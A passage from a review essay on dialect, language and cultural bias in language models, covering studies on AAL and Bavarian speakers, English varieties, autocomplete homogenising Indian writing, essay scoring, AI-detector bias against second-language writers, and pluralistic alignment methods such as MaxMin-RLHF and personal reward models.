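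To test whether the models were only reacting to what looked like bad spelling, Bui and colleagues also garbled standard German by altering about half of the words. The models rated writers of dialect less favorably than writers of garbled text on nearly every trait, so errors alone don't explain the result. Within each model family, the larger version was usually more biased.

In one respect these findings differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models showed less bias when the prompt named a racial group. Telling the models that a person "writes in Bavarian dialect" usually produced more bias than showing them the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found a similar effect in two of their models when they labelled the tweets. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race without giving much thought to dialect names.

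### Replies to ten kinds of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, and counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies had 78% as many features as the messages for American English and 72% for British English, but only 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan. For Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English and for AAL, the figure was between 2% and 4%. Nigerian raters may have influenced how formal chatbots are, but they did not lead GPT-3.5 to write Nigerian English.

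The contrast is smaller than it looks, because many of the features counted as American or British are standard grammar, such as the "-s" in "that helps". A reply in any standard English would contain them. Spelling is a better test, and British spellings appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

Speakers of each variety then rated the replies. Replies to the other eight varieties were rated 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than replies to American and British English, and raters thought the model had understood the message less well. These replies were also rated about 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other ratings. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a standard variety may itself come across as respectful. Replies to AAL were an exception on stereotyping, with ratings no worse than those for the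 standard varieties. The messages came from different sources (Reddit for American and British English, personal letters for several others), so some of the differences may be due to what people wrote about.

When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, its replies became more stereotyping and showed less understanding. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but dialect speakers found them 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean described an exaggerated attempt at Singlish as "slightly cringeworthy".

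Both models are now old, and newer ones vary more. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening of a text in AAL and compared the probabilities they assigned to an AAL continuation and a standard one. All six assigned the standard continuation a higher probability. But when asked to choose between the two, the models did not always favor it. Gemma 3 picked the AAL continuation 63% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Phi-4 picked the standard one 60% of the time.

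### American over British English

Even British English, which has prestige, a long literary tradition and official status in many countries, is less common than American English in chatbots' answers. In *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten models everyday and encyclopedic questions and measured whether the answers leaned American or British. They checked whether short phrases from each answer were more common in American or British books. Between 66% and 79% of the answers leaned American.

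Asking GPT-4o for British English reduced the share of its answers classed as American from 79% to 45% for encyclopedic questions and from 77% to 35% for informal ones. Some of the remaining American share may be measurement error, since most phrases are common in both countries and each answer has to be classed as one or the other.

Pretraining text could explain the default to American English without preference tuning. Nayeem and Rafiei applied the same measure to six collections of pretraining text and found that 72% to 80% of the text leaned American, about the same as the models' answers. Most tokenizers also split British spellings into 3% to 5% more pieces than American spellings.

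The British case helps test explanations of the AAL results, because a model can flatten a variety that is less common in the training data without treating it as inferior. For AAL and Bavarian, the matched-guise tests show that the models also treat the speakers as inferior.

### What speakers want from a chatbot

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) found that AAL speakers preferred a chatbot that used standard English to one that used AAL, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAL, showed them short videos and asked hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One chatbot offered suggestions in standard English and another in AAL. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

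Participants trusted the standard chatbot more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. These effects were small (0.12 to 0.21), but the preference was clearer when participants had to choose between the two chatbots (0.44). The figures cover only the roughly 399 participants who recognised that the AAL chatbot was using AAL.

Participants' comments partly explain this. One said that the AAL chatbot "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of such a chatbot if its programmers weren't Black. A few called its English improper. But others liked it, and one said, "Her answers felt more like me talking". People don't always reject a chatbot that talks like them. A parallel group of 487 people who used Queer slang had no overall preference between a standard chatbot and one that used their slang.

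Participants judged GPT-4's version of AAL in ten stock phrases that at least four of five checkers had recognised as AAL. Participants might have judged better AAL more favourably. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much AAL a chatbot used in 100 conversations, which AAL-speaking students rated. Standard English scored best on every quality, and ratings fell as the amount of AAL rose. The versions with the most AAL relied on respelled pronunciation, much like Mire and colleagues' translations. Finch and colleagues think this made these versions sound exaggerated and offensive.

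With spoken chatbots, by contrast, the students rated standard English in an African American voice above standard English in a standard American voice. They also rated light use of AAL in the African American voice well for warmth and similarity to themselves. These results are preliminary, since only 12 students rated the written chatbots and eight rated the spoken ones, but they suggest that people may welcome a familiar voice and still find written imitation of their dialect fake.

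Understanding a dialect, respecting its speakers and imitating it are therefore different goals, and a developer can pursue one without the others.

A model understands AAL if it answers a question in AAL as well as the same question in WME. The guessing game and Yang's reasoning tests measure this, and no speaker in these studies objected to a model understanding their dialect. A Jamaican participant in Fleisig and colleagues' study was "kind of impressed" at how much the model understood. Developers could teach a model to understand AAL without teaching it to write AAL by training it on requests in AAL paired with good answers in WME.

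Respect means not judging a person's intelligence, manners or suitability for a job by their dialect, and not talking down to them. A model can understand every word a person writes and still fail at this. Results from the larger German models suggest that greater ability doesn't help, and may make a model better at identifying the speakers it treats with less respect.

Most of the AAL speakers in these studies preferred replies in standard English, which is evidence against the idea that imitating a user's dialect more is fairer. A reward model that favours a WME reply to an AAL request therefore often matches their preference. This weakens the case for counting Mire and colleagues' third result as a harm but doesn't eliminate it, because people who have heard all their lives that their English is improper may have learned to expect standard English from anything official. Finch and colleagues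 think preferences could change as people get used to other kinds of chatbot. For now, replying in standard English by default and in AAL on request would suit most of the participants.

The request matters most when the words should be the user's own. A playwright may want dialogue in AAL, and a reward model that marks AAL down would push the chatbot to write it badly or make it more standard. The tenant may want help with a statement to the housing office. Leaving "the heat be off" would keep the tenant's voice, and "the heating keeps failing" would keep the meaning for an official who doesn't know AAL. "The heat is off" would lose both the tenant's voice and the point that the problem recurs.

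## Non-Western ways of writing and arguing

A user can ask a chatbot to leave "the heat be off" unchanged, but can't give instructions to an autocomplete tool, which suggests how to finish a sentence while the writer is still deciding what to say. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested how such a tool changes the writing of Indians and Americans in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*.

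### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

The study's participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each spent their whole lives in one country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. For the Indians, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

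Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the Indian and American texts were on each task. The average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did (1 would mean identical embeddings). They also compared each group's texts written with suggestions to the other group's texts written without them. With suggestions, Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

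Both effects are small, and the significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every pair of texts as a separate observation, although the 2,784 unaided pairs come from only 53 people. The Indians also accepted more suggestions, so the tool had more chances to change their writing. Agarwal and colleagues count this heavier reliance as part of the cultural effect, which is reasonable if the question is what happens when Indians use the tool. But the results don't show that each suggestion changed an Indian's writing more than an American's.

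Embeddings also mix topic with style. An Indian who writes about sushi instead of biryani will look more American whatever their style, and three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi, while none without suggestions did. The email task is a better test because everyone was asking for the same thing. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. But there were only 118 emails, and where GPT-4o had supplied much of the wording, the classifier was partly guessing nationality from words the writer hadn't chosen.

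The essays about Diwali illustrate the change. One participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, explained the festival for outsiders, calling it "the biggest festival in India" and mentioning eating "traditional Indian breakfast items" without naming any. An essay on biryani written without suggestions specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised "rich flavors and spices".

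Different people wrote these essays, so comparing them can't show what the suggestions removed. The researchers also overstate the contrast. They list bursting firecrackers among the details missing from the assisted essays, but the assisted Diwali essay they print mentions fireworks, oil lamps and painting the house.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the writing lost detail and its wording changed. They did not measure whether the writers also changed the order of their points or the kinds of reasons they gave, and they did not test a base model for comparison.

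### Answers in other languages

A chatbot's replies in other languages may still follow English habits. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) asked six open models to describe 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French, then compared the results with Wikipedia articles that people had written separately in each language, not translated. The table shows the distance from human vocabulary and grammar for two of the models, along with the distance between two samples of human text. A lower number means more natural text.

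| | Vocabulary: people | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Grammar: people | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| French | 24.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 12.1 |

All six models had less natural vocabulary in Chinese and French than in English. The grammar results are less consistent. Llama 3.1 was further from human grammar in English than in Chinese, which is hard to explain by the influence of English. Qwen2, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote less natural Chinese than Llama in both vocabulary and grammar, so a developer's home country is a poor guide to how well its model writes the local language.

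Guo and colleagues also used DPO to train models to prefer human-written Chinese answers to deliberately distorted ones, and the models' Chinese became more natural. Preference tuning can therefore move a model towards native writing if the training pairs reward it. But the models are older, and the test covers only encyclopedic description, not argument.

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026), a more recent but smaller test, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts three times in each of six European languages. French answers averaged 266 words and German ones 205, though German needs fewer words because it joins nouns into compounds. Lists appeared in 75% of the French answers, 72% of the English ones and 64% of the German and Romanian ones. With 36 answers per language, the difference in lists between French and German is only four answers.

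Baluta, a professional language assessor, also looked for cultural knowledge. When asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude gave advice that read like a translation from English. It mentioned none of the Orthodox customs Baluta expected, such as *parastas* (a memorial service) or *colivă* (a dish of boiled wheat). Yet when Claude described a rainy city in Romanian, it compared umbrellas to mushrooms after rain, an image Baluta considers distinctly Romanian.

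### Politeness in Japanese

Translation is a good test of manners because the message should stay the same. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate into Japanese five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. One prompt only requested a translation, a second identified the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and a third also explained Japanese business etiquette.

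The plain translation already dropped the pronoun "I", as Japanese usually does, but it kept first names, which can offend in a Japanese office. Naming the reader in the prompt was enough to change the first names to surnames. It also raised the number of intensifiers, which mostly strengthened apologies and thanks, from seven to twelve. Directness barely changed under any of the prompts.

Fifty native speakers rated the translations for politeness, directness and formality on a seven-point scale. The plain versions averaged 5.52, those written for a named reader 5.72 and those written with etiquette instructions 5.83. Both kinds of guidance raised the ratings, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The plain versions kept the American manner, and readers still found them fairly appropriate.

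The etiquette instructions can lead a model to change what the writer said, which the ratings don't measure. In one email, the employee asked for a deadline extension because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This is a conventional form of modesty, but it also has the employee admit a fault they hadn't admitted. A user who can't read Japanese wouldn't notice the change.

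These results concern politeness. Tenzer and colleagues counted polite devices but did not measure whether the request moved later in the email, where it appears in the Hong Kong business letters that Connor describes.

### Answering in Korean and answering as a Korean

Researchers often study other cultures by asking a model, in English, to respond as a native speaker of another language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this gives the same advice as asking in the language itself. They took 600 questions about work, friends and family from an English-language forum and translated them into 12 languages. They then asked eight models to choose between confronting the other person, taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise, and stepping back.

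| How the models answered | Confront | Less direct | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The persona reduced confrontation about a third as much as changing the language did. In longer answers, personas led to more friendly words but less concrete advice and less attention to the other person's feelings. On the last two measures, the gap between the two methods was smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages, even though their speakers' cultures are further from English-speaking ones.

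Won and Hu did not ask speakers of these languages what they would advise, so the less confrontational answers may not be more authentic. The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum. Still, the experiment shows that testing a model by naming a country and asking for its manners, as Havaldar and colleagues did, may not predict what the model writes in that country's language.

### Tests of argument structure

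The best evidence on how models arrange an argument comes from essays in English. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from *New York Times* debates with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. The models often opened with a direct claim and moved quickly to proposals. They went straight from supporting a claim to making a proposal in 29.4% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the human writers. A comparison using longer essays from *Boston Review* showed the same tendency.

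This complicates the idea that models argue in a Western way. Both publications are American, so the models' essays are more rigidly structured than the opinion writing we would expect them to resemble. An early thesis followed by a recommendation is closer to a school essay or a business memo. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators of human preference favour the models' essays, which could reinforce the pattern if developers train on such judgements.

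Some less common kinds of argument disappeared too. In a debate on whether Americans are obsessed with cleanliness, all five models' typical answers recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the rest. One of the nine human writers argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, and another that purification rituals are a search for the sacred. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for varied essays, each of those arguments came from only one model. Only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones, but these figures exaggerate the contrast because the researchers had first reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removes the unusual ones.

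If automated judges favor an English structure, they should give lower scores to writers who learned another one. Gayed (2026) looked for this effect in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, using 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The essays came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 languages, and human raters had placed each in a low, medium or high band. Gayed trained a Gemma 3 model on 480 other scored essays, then used it to score each of the 12,100 out of five. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

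This may not be bias, because a group that writes better English on average will also have more essays near the top of each band. The last column estimates how large a gap this would cause by itself, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of essays in the three bands.

| Human raters' band | Gap in the model's scores | Gap expected from the width of the band |
|---|---|---|
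| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.21 |

By this rough estimate, the width of the bands explains most of the gap among the best essays but little of it among the weakest. Errors in the human ratings would explain some of the rest, since an essay rated too low is more likely to come from the stronger group. The remainder could reflect rhetoric, but also grammar, sentence structure or vocabulary, and Gayed can't separate them. The scores also don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. Hindi speakers did almost as well for their band as French speakers, while Telugu speakers, also from India, scored slightly below average.

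An indirect argument also works only if the reader recognises it as an argument. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), models often missed implied criticism and rhetorical questions, and in 2,030 of their errors they treated factual statements as neutral when the writer was using them to make a case. A judge with this weakness might miss the argument in the ferry story.

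Research on proverbs is related to this question but doesn't test it. *WISDOM* (2026) asked models to explain proverbs from many languages and match them with equivalents in other languages. The best open model, Qwen3, scored only 0.31 from human graders on its explanations, while commercial models did much better. But a model can explain a proverb correctly and still treat it as decoration rather than an argument when someone uses it to settle a dispute. *EssayBench* (2025), which covers Chinese essays, found that 15 models did better at argument and exposition than at narrative and description. GPT-4o graded the essays, so the difference may partly reflect its grading biases.

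The evidence on non-Western writing covers vocabulary, politeness, values and cultural detail much better than argument. None of these studies gives a judge two equally good essays, one that states its thesis first and one that withholds it, or tests how models weigh an appeal to an elder, scripture or oral history.

A proper test would need writers and readers from the tradition in question. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) distinguishes agreeing with an interpretation from judging it well supported. For example, a reader could reject a family's claim to grazing land but still accept the grandmother's account of where the cattle used to go as good evidence. Hershcovich and colleagues also warn that translating the rating terms can change what they measure. A Japanese reader's word for "clear" may not mean "thesis first", so researchers would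 have to develop the scoring guide locally before comparing countries.

### When the question format changes the answer

Many claims about a model's culture rest on multiple-choice questions, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing the question format can shift a model's answers more than countries typically differ. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data.

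Telling models to answer as people from a particular country didn't solve the problem. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from each other. In another experiment, models compared job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The models' preferences changed significantly on three of the six values tested when they had to give reasons before rating the letters.

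Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above others. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they forced it to choose, but when they made the more substantial change of adding a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The ranking therefore depends on the format, though GPT-4o may still have a preference, because developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer when one is available.

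The objection is most damaging to studies such as *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026). Negru and colleagues asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, and concluded that the models reflect the values of the countries that built them. They repeated each question five times and in two languages, which guards against some kinds of chance. But their main comparison uses only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, so it necessarily overstates the difference between the groups.

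The objection applies less to Ryan and colleagues' finding that training moved models towards American opinion, because they compared versions of the same model on the same questions. Their test is still worth repeating with the options reversed. Won and Hu tried three wordings of the persona on a subset of the questions and found a difference in the same direction each time, but the gap of 3.5 percentage points in confrontation could depend on which three actions they offered. The objection applies little to Agarwal and colleagues, Guo and colleagues or Kim and colleagues, who analysed whole texts instead of choices from a list.

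### Detectors and second-language writers

Software that claims to detect AI writing can harm second-language writers more directly than a low style score, because a false alarm may lead to an accusation of cheating. The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from Liang and colleagues (2023). In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, they ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays written by people. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders.

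Detectors of that generation relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and second-language writers tend to use a narrower range of words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%, so using ChatGPT could have made students less likely to be flagged.

Chatbots and detectors have changed since then, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about a detector that a university uses today. The accusations against Kenyan students show the harm a false alarm can do, but not how often false alarms happen. The essays Gayed used would make a good test of current detectors because people wrote them in 2006 and 2007, so every alarm would be false. Comparing essays within a band would partly separate the effect of a writer's first language from that of weak English, and 1,100 essays per language are enough to distinguish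 a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 4%. However, the collection is public, and a detector trained on these essays would look fairer than it is.

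## What alignment for plural values would require of style

If Japanese readers wrote their own scoring guide for essays, developers could learn how those readers judge an argument. But developers would still have to decide how a chatbot should write for people who have learned many different norms. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to design AI systems for people with different values and preferences, has mostly dealt with this problem for opinions, but much of it also applies to style.

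### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The "Overton window" is a political term for the range of views the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

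Suppose herders have grazed cattle on a pasture for generations but have no title to it, and the government wants to lease it to a farming company. A user asks a chatbot whether the herders' claim should stop the lease.

| Kind of pluralism | Applied to views | Applied to style |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer sets out the main positions on the lease | One answer combines a legal summary, a herder's quoted account and a passage from a petition |
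| Steerable | The model argues the herders' case on request | The model argues it as an elder would before a council, on request |
| Distributional | The model backs the herders as often as the population does | The model uses testimony, stories and legal argument as often as the population does |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the range of reasonable views by surveying people, grouping similar answers and polling on which ones are reasonable. A developer could do the same for styles by asking herders, officials and company staff which ways of making a case they would take seriously. Including different views carries the known risk of false balance, where a fringe opinion gets as much space as a well-supported one. Including different styles adds the risk that readers hear from a person on only one side, as when an answer quotes a herder at length but reduces the company's case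 to a statistic. A fairer answer might also quote a villager who hopes for a job on the farm.

Steering is easy to mistake for success. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that a model can change its answers on request without getting any closer to the people it is supposed to represent. They suggest measuring

gain = D(default, people) − D(steered, people)

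where D is the distance between two sets of answers. Suppose 40% of the herders' own petitions open with the history of the land, compared with 5% of the chatbot's default answers. Asked for a herder's style, the chatbot opens every answer that way. The distance was 35 percentage points and is now 60, so the gain is −25. The chatbot has changed its style a great deal and now matches the herders less well than before.

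Distributional pluralism suits a single user badly, since chance would decide whether they got a story or a legal summary. It is more useful to a developer who wants to know what kinds of writing a model leaves out. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured such omissions using Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human passage as "reached" if at least one of a model's stories was close to it in meaning. On average, five open models reached about 53% as many passages as an equally large sample of human writing did. In the best-performing run, the passages the model missed had more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the books. But the fans were writing for one another, while the models were told to write stories of 200 to 250 words, so Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from the models.

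A good overall match can also hide large errors. Suppose there are as many herders as officials, and herders rely on testimony in 80% of their arguments while officials do so in 20%. A chatbot that reversed the two figures would misrepresent both groups and still match the overall rate of 50% exactly. Wu and Bodhwani give the same example for opinions.

### Many views in one voice

A chatbot could cover all the main positions on the lease like this:

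> Supporters of the claim argue that long use creates a right to the land even without a title. Opponents argue that the lease would bring jobs. Others propose a lease that keeps a corridor open for cattle.

An elder might have made the first argument differently:

> My father is buried by the second well. The year the river failed we brought the cattle there, and nobody asked us for a paper.

The summary is fair and includes different views, but it puts all of them in the language of a civil servant. It also changes the evidence. The elder mentions a grave, a well and a drought, all of which a land commission could check, but never a right. The summary replaces these details with "long use".

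Common ways of evaluating summaries would not detect this loss. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten public questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated summaries on how well they captured the rater's own opinion, and on informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy decisions. Neutrality and policy suitability favour institutional style, and none of the four criteria measures whether a summary keeps anyone's way of speaking. The 18 models in the final comparison also tended to under-represent minority positions, so the content, too, was less plural than it should have been.

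Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, also found limited coverage of views. In their study of 1,208 Americans and 60 questions, eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means full coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between these scores and political neutrality, so a neutral tone doesn't indicate that an answer includes everyone's view.

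*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of how tuning affects variety. It attributes much of the apparent loss to dropping poor answers and to combining information that a base model would spread over several answers into one longer answer. That may suit someone who wants to know the arguments. But if the base model's separate answers also differed in voice, combining them would lose that difference even though it kept the information. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes such combination an explicit goal, training one small model to give many perspectives in a single response.

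### A reward model for each group

Developers can train several reward models instead of using a single averaged reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the typical approach as sorting raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices and fitting a reward model to each group. This requires several choices from every rater. It also requires candidate answers that differ in style, which ordinary sampling rarely produces.

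*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups raters by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeating. In a test with 60 raters from two groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated all the raters, following instructions that gave the two groups different preferences, and real people's preferences are less clearly divided.

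They also tested a single reward model. When the two groups were equally large, it correctly predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42%, worse than guessing, for the second.

Grouping works best when a group's members agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves that a method can guarantee a group much better results if one policy nearly satisfies every member. Countries are poor candidates because taste seems to vary more within them than between them. A herders' association or a profession might work better. Groups found by an algorithm may predict choices well without corresponding to any real community.

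A developer who has several reward models must also decide how much each one counts. If they all count equally, splitting one group into two would double its influence without anyone changing their mind. Weighting by population brings back the majority's advantage. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers developers who can collect only a limited amount of feedback. It proves that maximising the average benefit can leave some groups' needs unmet even when the budget would cover everyone's, and that suitable weights can correct this. Choosing those weights is still a political decision.

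### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the benefit to whichever group is worst served. At each step of training, their method finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest score, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how this can change the winning style. In this example, herding families make up 20% of readers.

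| Answer | Other readers | Herding families | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional summary | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| Elder's account alone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Summary that quotes the elder | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.7 |

The average favours the institutional summary, while the worst-served rule favours the summary with the quotation. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-served rule as concern about inequality grows. The geometric mean lies between them and, in this example, narrowly favours the quotation.

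In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the simulated members of one group preferred the MaxMin chatbot's answers to the original model's 60% of the time. With a single reward model, the figure was 52% when the groups were equal in size and 45% when the other group was ten times larger. The other group's figure stayed between 55% and 58%. The 52% figure is the fairer comparison, because the MaxMin version appears to have learned from equal groups too. All these figures come from 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

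The rule can give a tiny group too much power. Suppose 1% of readers dislike all three answers and score the institutional summary 0.15 and the others 0.10. Because these readers are now the worst served, the rule picks the institutional summary, which raises their score by 0.05 and lowers the herding families' score by 0.5. The rule also assumes that scores from different reward models are comparable, although under the Bradley-Terry formula only differences within one model are meaningful. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less compute, notes that training several reward models is compute-intensive and that balancing them makes training unstable.

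### A range of scores, or a reward model for each person

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, needs only ordinary comparisons and no information about the raters, although it helps to have many people judge the same answers. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people rated. If the elder's account got a wide range of scores, the chatbot could offer it as an option instead of dropping it. But a wide range does not show who disagrees or why. The cause could be that herders and officials value testimony differently, or that half the raters found the translation confusing.

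A personal reward model predicts what one person will prefer, usually from their earlier choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) adds the ratings of similar users to make up for a user's short history. Its 8-billion-parameter version improved on the best earlier method by an average of 2.77% on data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and its 70-billion version by 1.99%. Adding more similar users did not always help.

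Larger models are not a reliable solution either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the 20-billion-parameter version of the reward model InternLM2 scored lower than the 7-billion version in all three categories (63% against 66% in the first, for example). But *PersRM-R1* (2025), which learns a person's preferences from one or a few examples, found that bigger models were more accurate. The two papers used different tests, so size may help with some kinds of personal preference and not with others.

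New users have no history for a personal reward model to learn from, and collecting that history means keeping a record of what they liked. A person's taste also depends on the task. A herder might like blunt advice from a chatbot but want it to write a formal letter to the ministry. Even a perfect personal reward model would not make a chatbot pluralistic in Sorensen and colleagues' first sense, because a user who always got their favourite style would never see anyone else's.

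### Style set by the user

The simplest method is to let users describe the style they want or paste in a sample of their writing. This requires no ratings, but current training may make models worse at using such descriptions and samples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave base models and their tuned versions a few examples of how a person or process had responded, then measured how well they predicted the next response. The tasks included survey answers, written opinions and choices between chatbot replies. Tuned models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On free-text tasks, they predicted the next response less well in 117 of 144 comparisons.

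The researchers suspect that tuning gives models tendencies too strong for a few examples to override. They instead train a base model on many collections of varied responses, each from a single person or source, so that it learns to adjust to the examples it is given. The resulting models usually matched the base models and sometimes did better. These tests don't isolate preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning, and few concern style itself. Still, they suggest that a user who pastes three of their own letters into a chatbot may get back prose closer to the chatbot's usual style than a base model would produce.

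User control is also limited because people who have only seen chatbots write like an encyclopedia may not think to ask for another style, so the default still matters.

### Knowing a user's culture and acting on it

A chatbot could also guess what a user wants. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that models are good at inferring a user's cultural context but poor at using it in their answers. In the test conversations, the user drops hints about where they live, such as buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop. The user then asks about a picture, for example what temperature it shows. The answer should be in Celsius for someone in France and in Fahrenheit for an American.

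After one hint, the models could name the right country about 80% of the time when asked, and after two hints almost always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap. Miao and colleagues tested only small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may need less help.

Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because countries have standard ones. Almost everyone in France uses Celsius, but no way of arguing about land is nearly as common there. A chatbot that acted more readily on its guesses about users would give more temperatures in the right unit, but it might also misjudge the style that more people prefer.

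In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local norm conflicts with an individual's preference. For example, someone who values honesty might wonder whether to correct a coworker in public in a country where people expect indirect criticism. Llama and GPT chose the preference more often than the other models, while Mistral almost always chose the norm. Post-training pushed Llama and Qwen towards personal preference but Mistral and DeepSeek towards the norm, so its effect varied by model.

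The country in the scenario affected the models' answers more than anyone's age or gender. On average, the models gave more weight to personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. A blunt person in Seoul might therefore get more advice to conform than an equally blunt person in Chicago.

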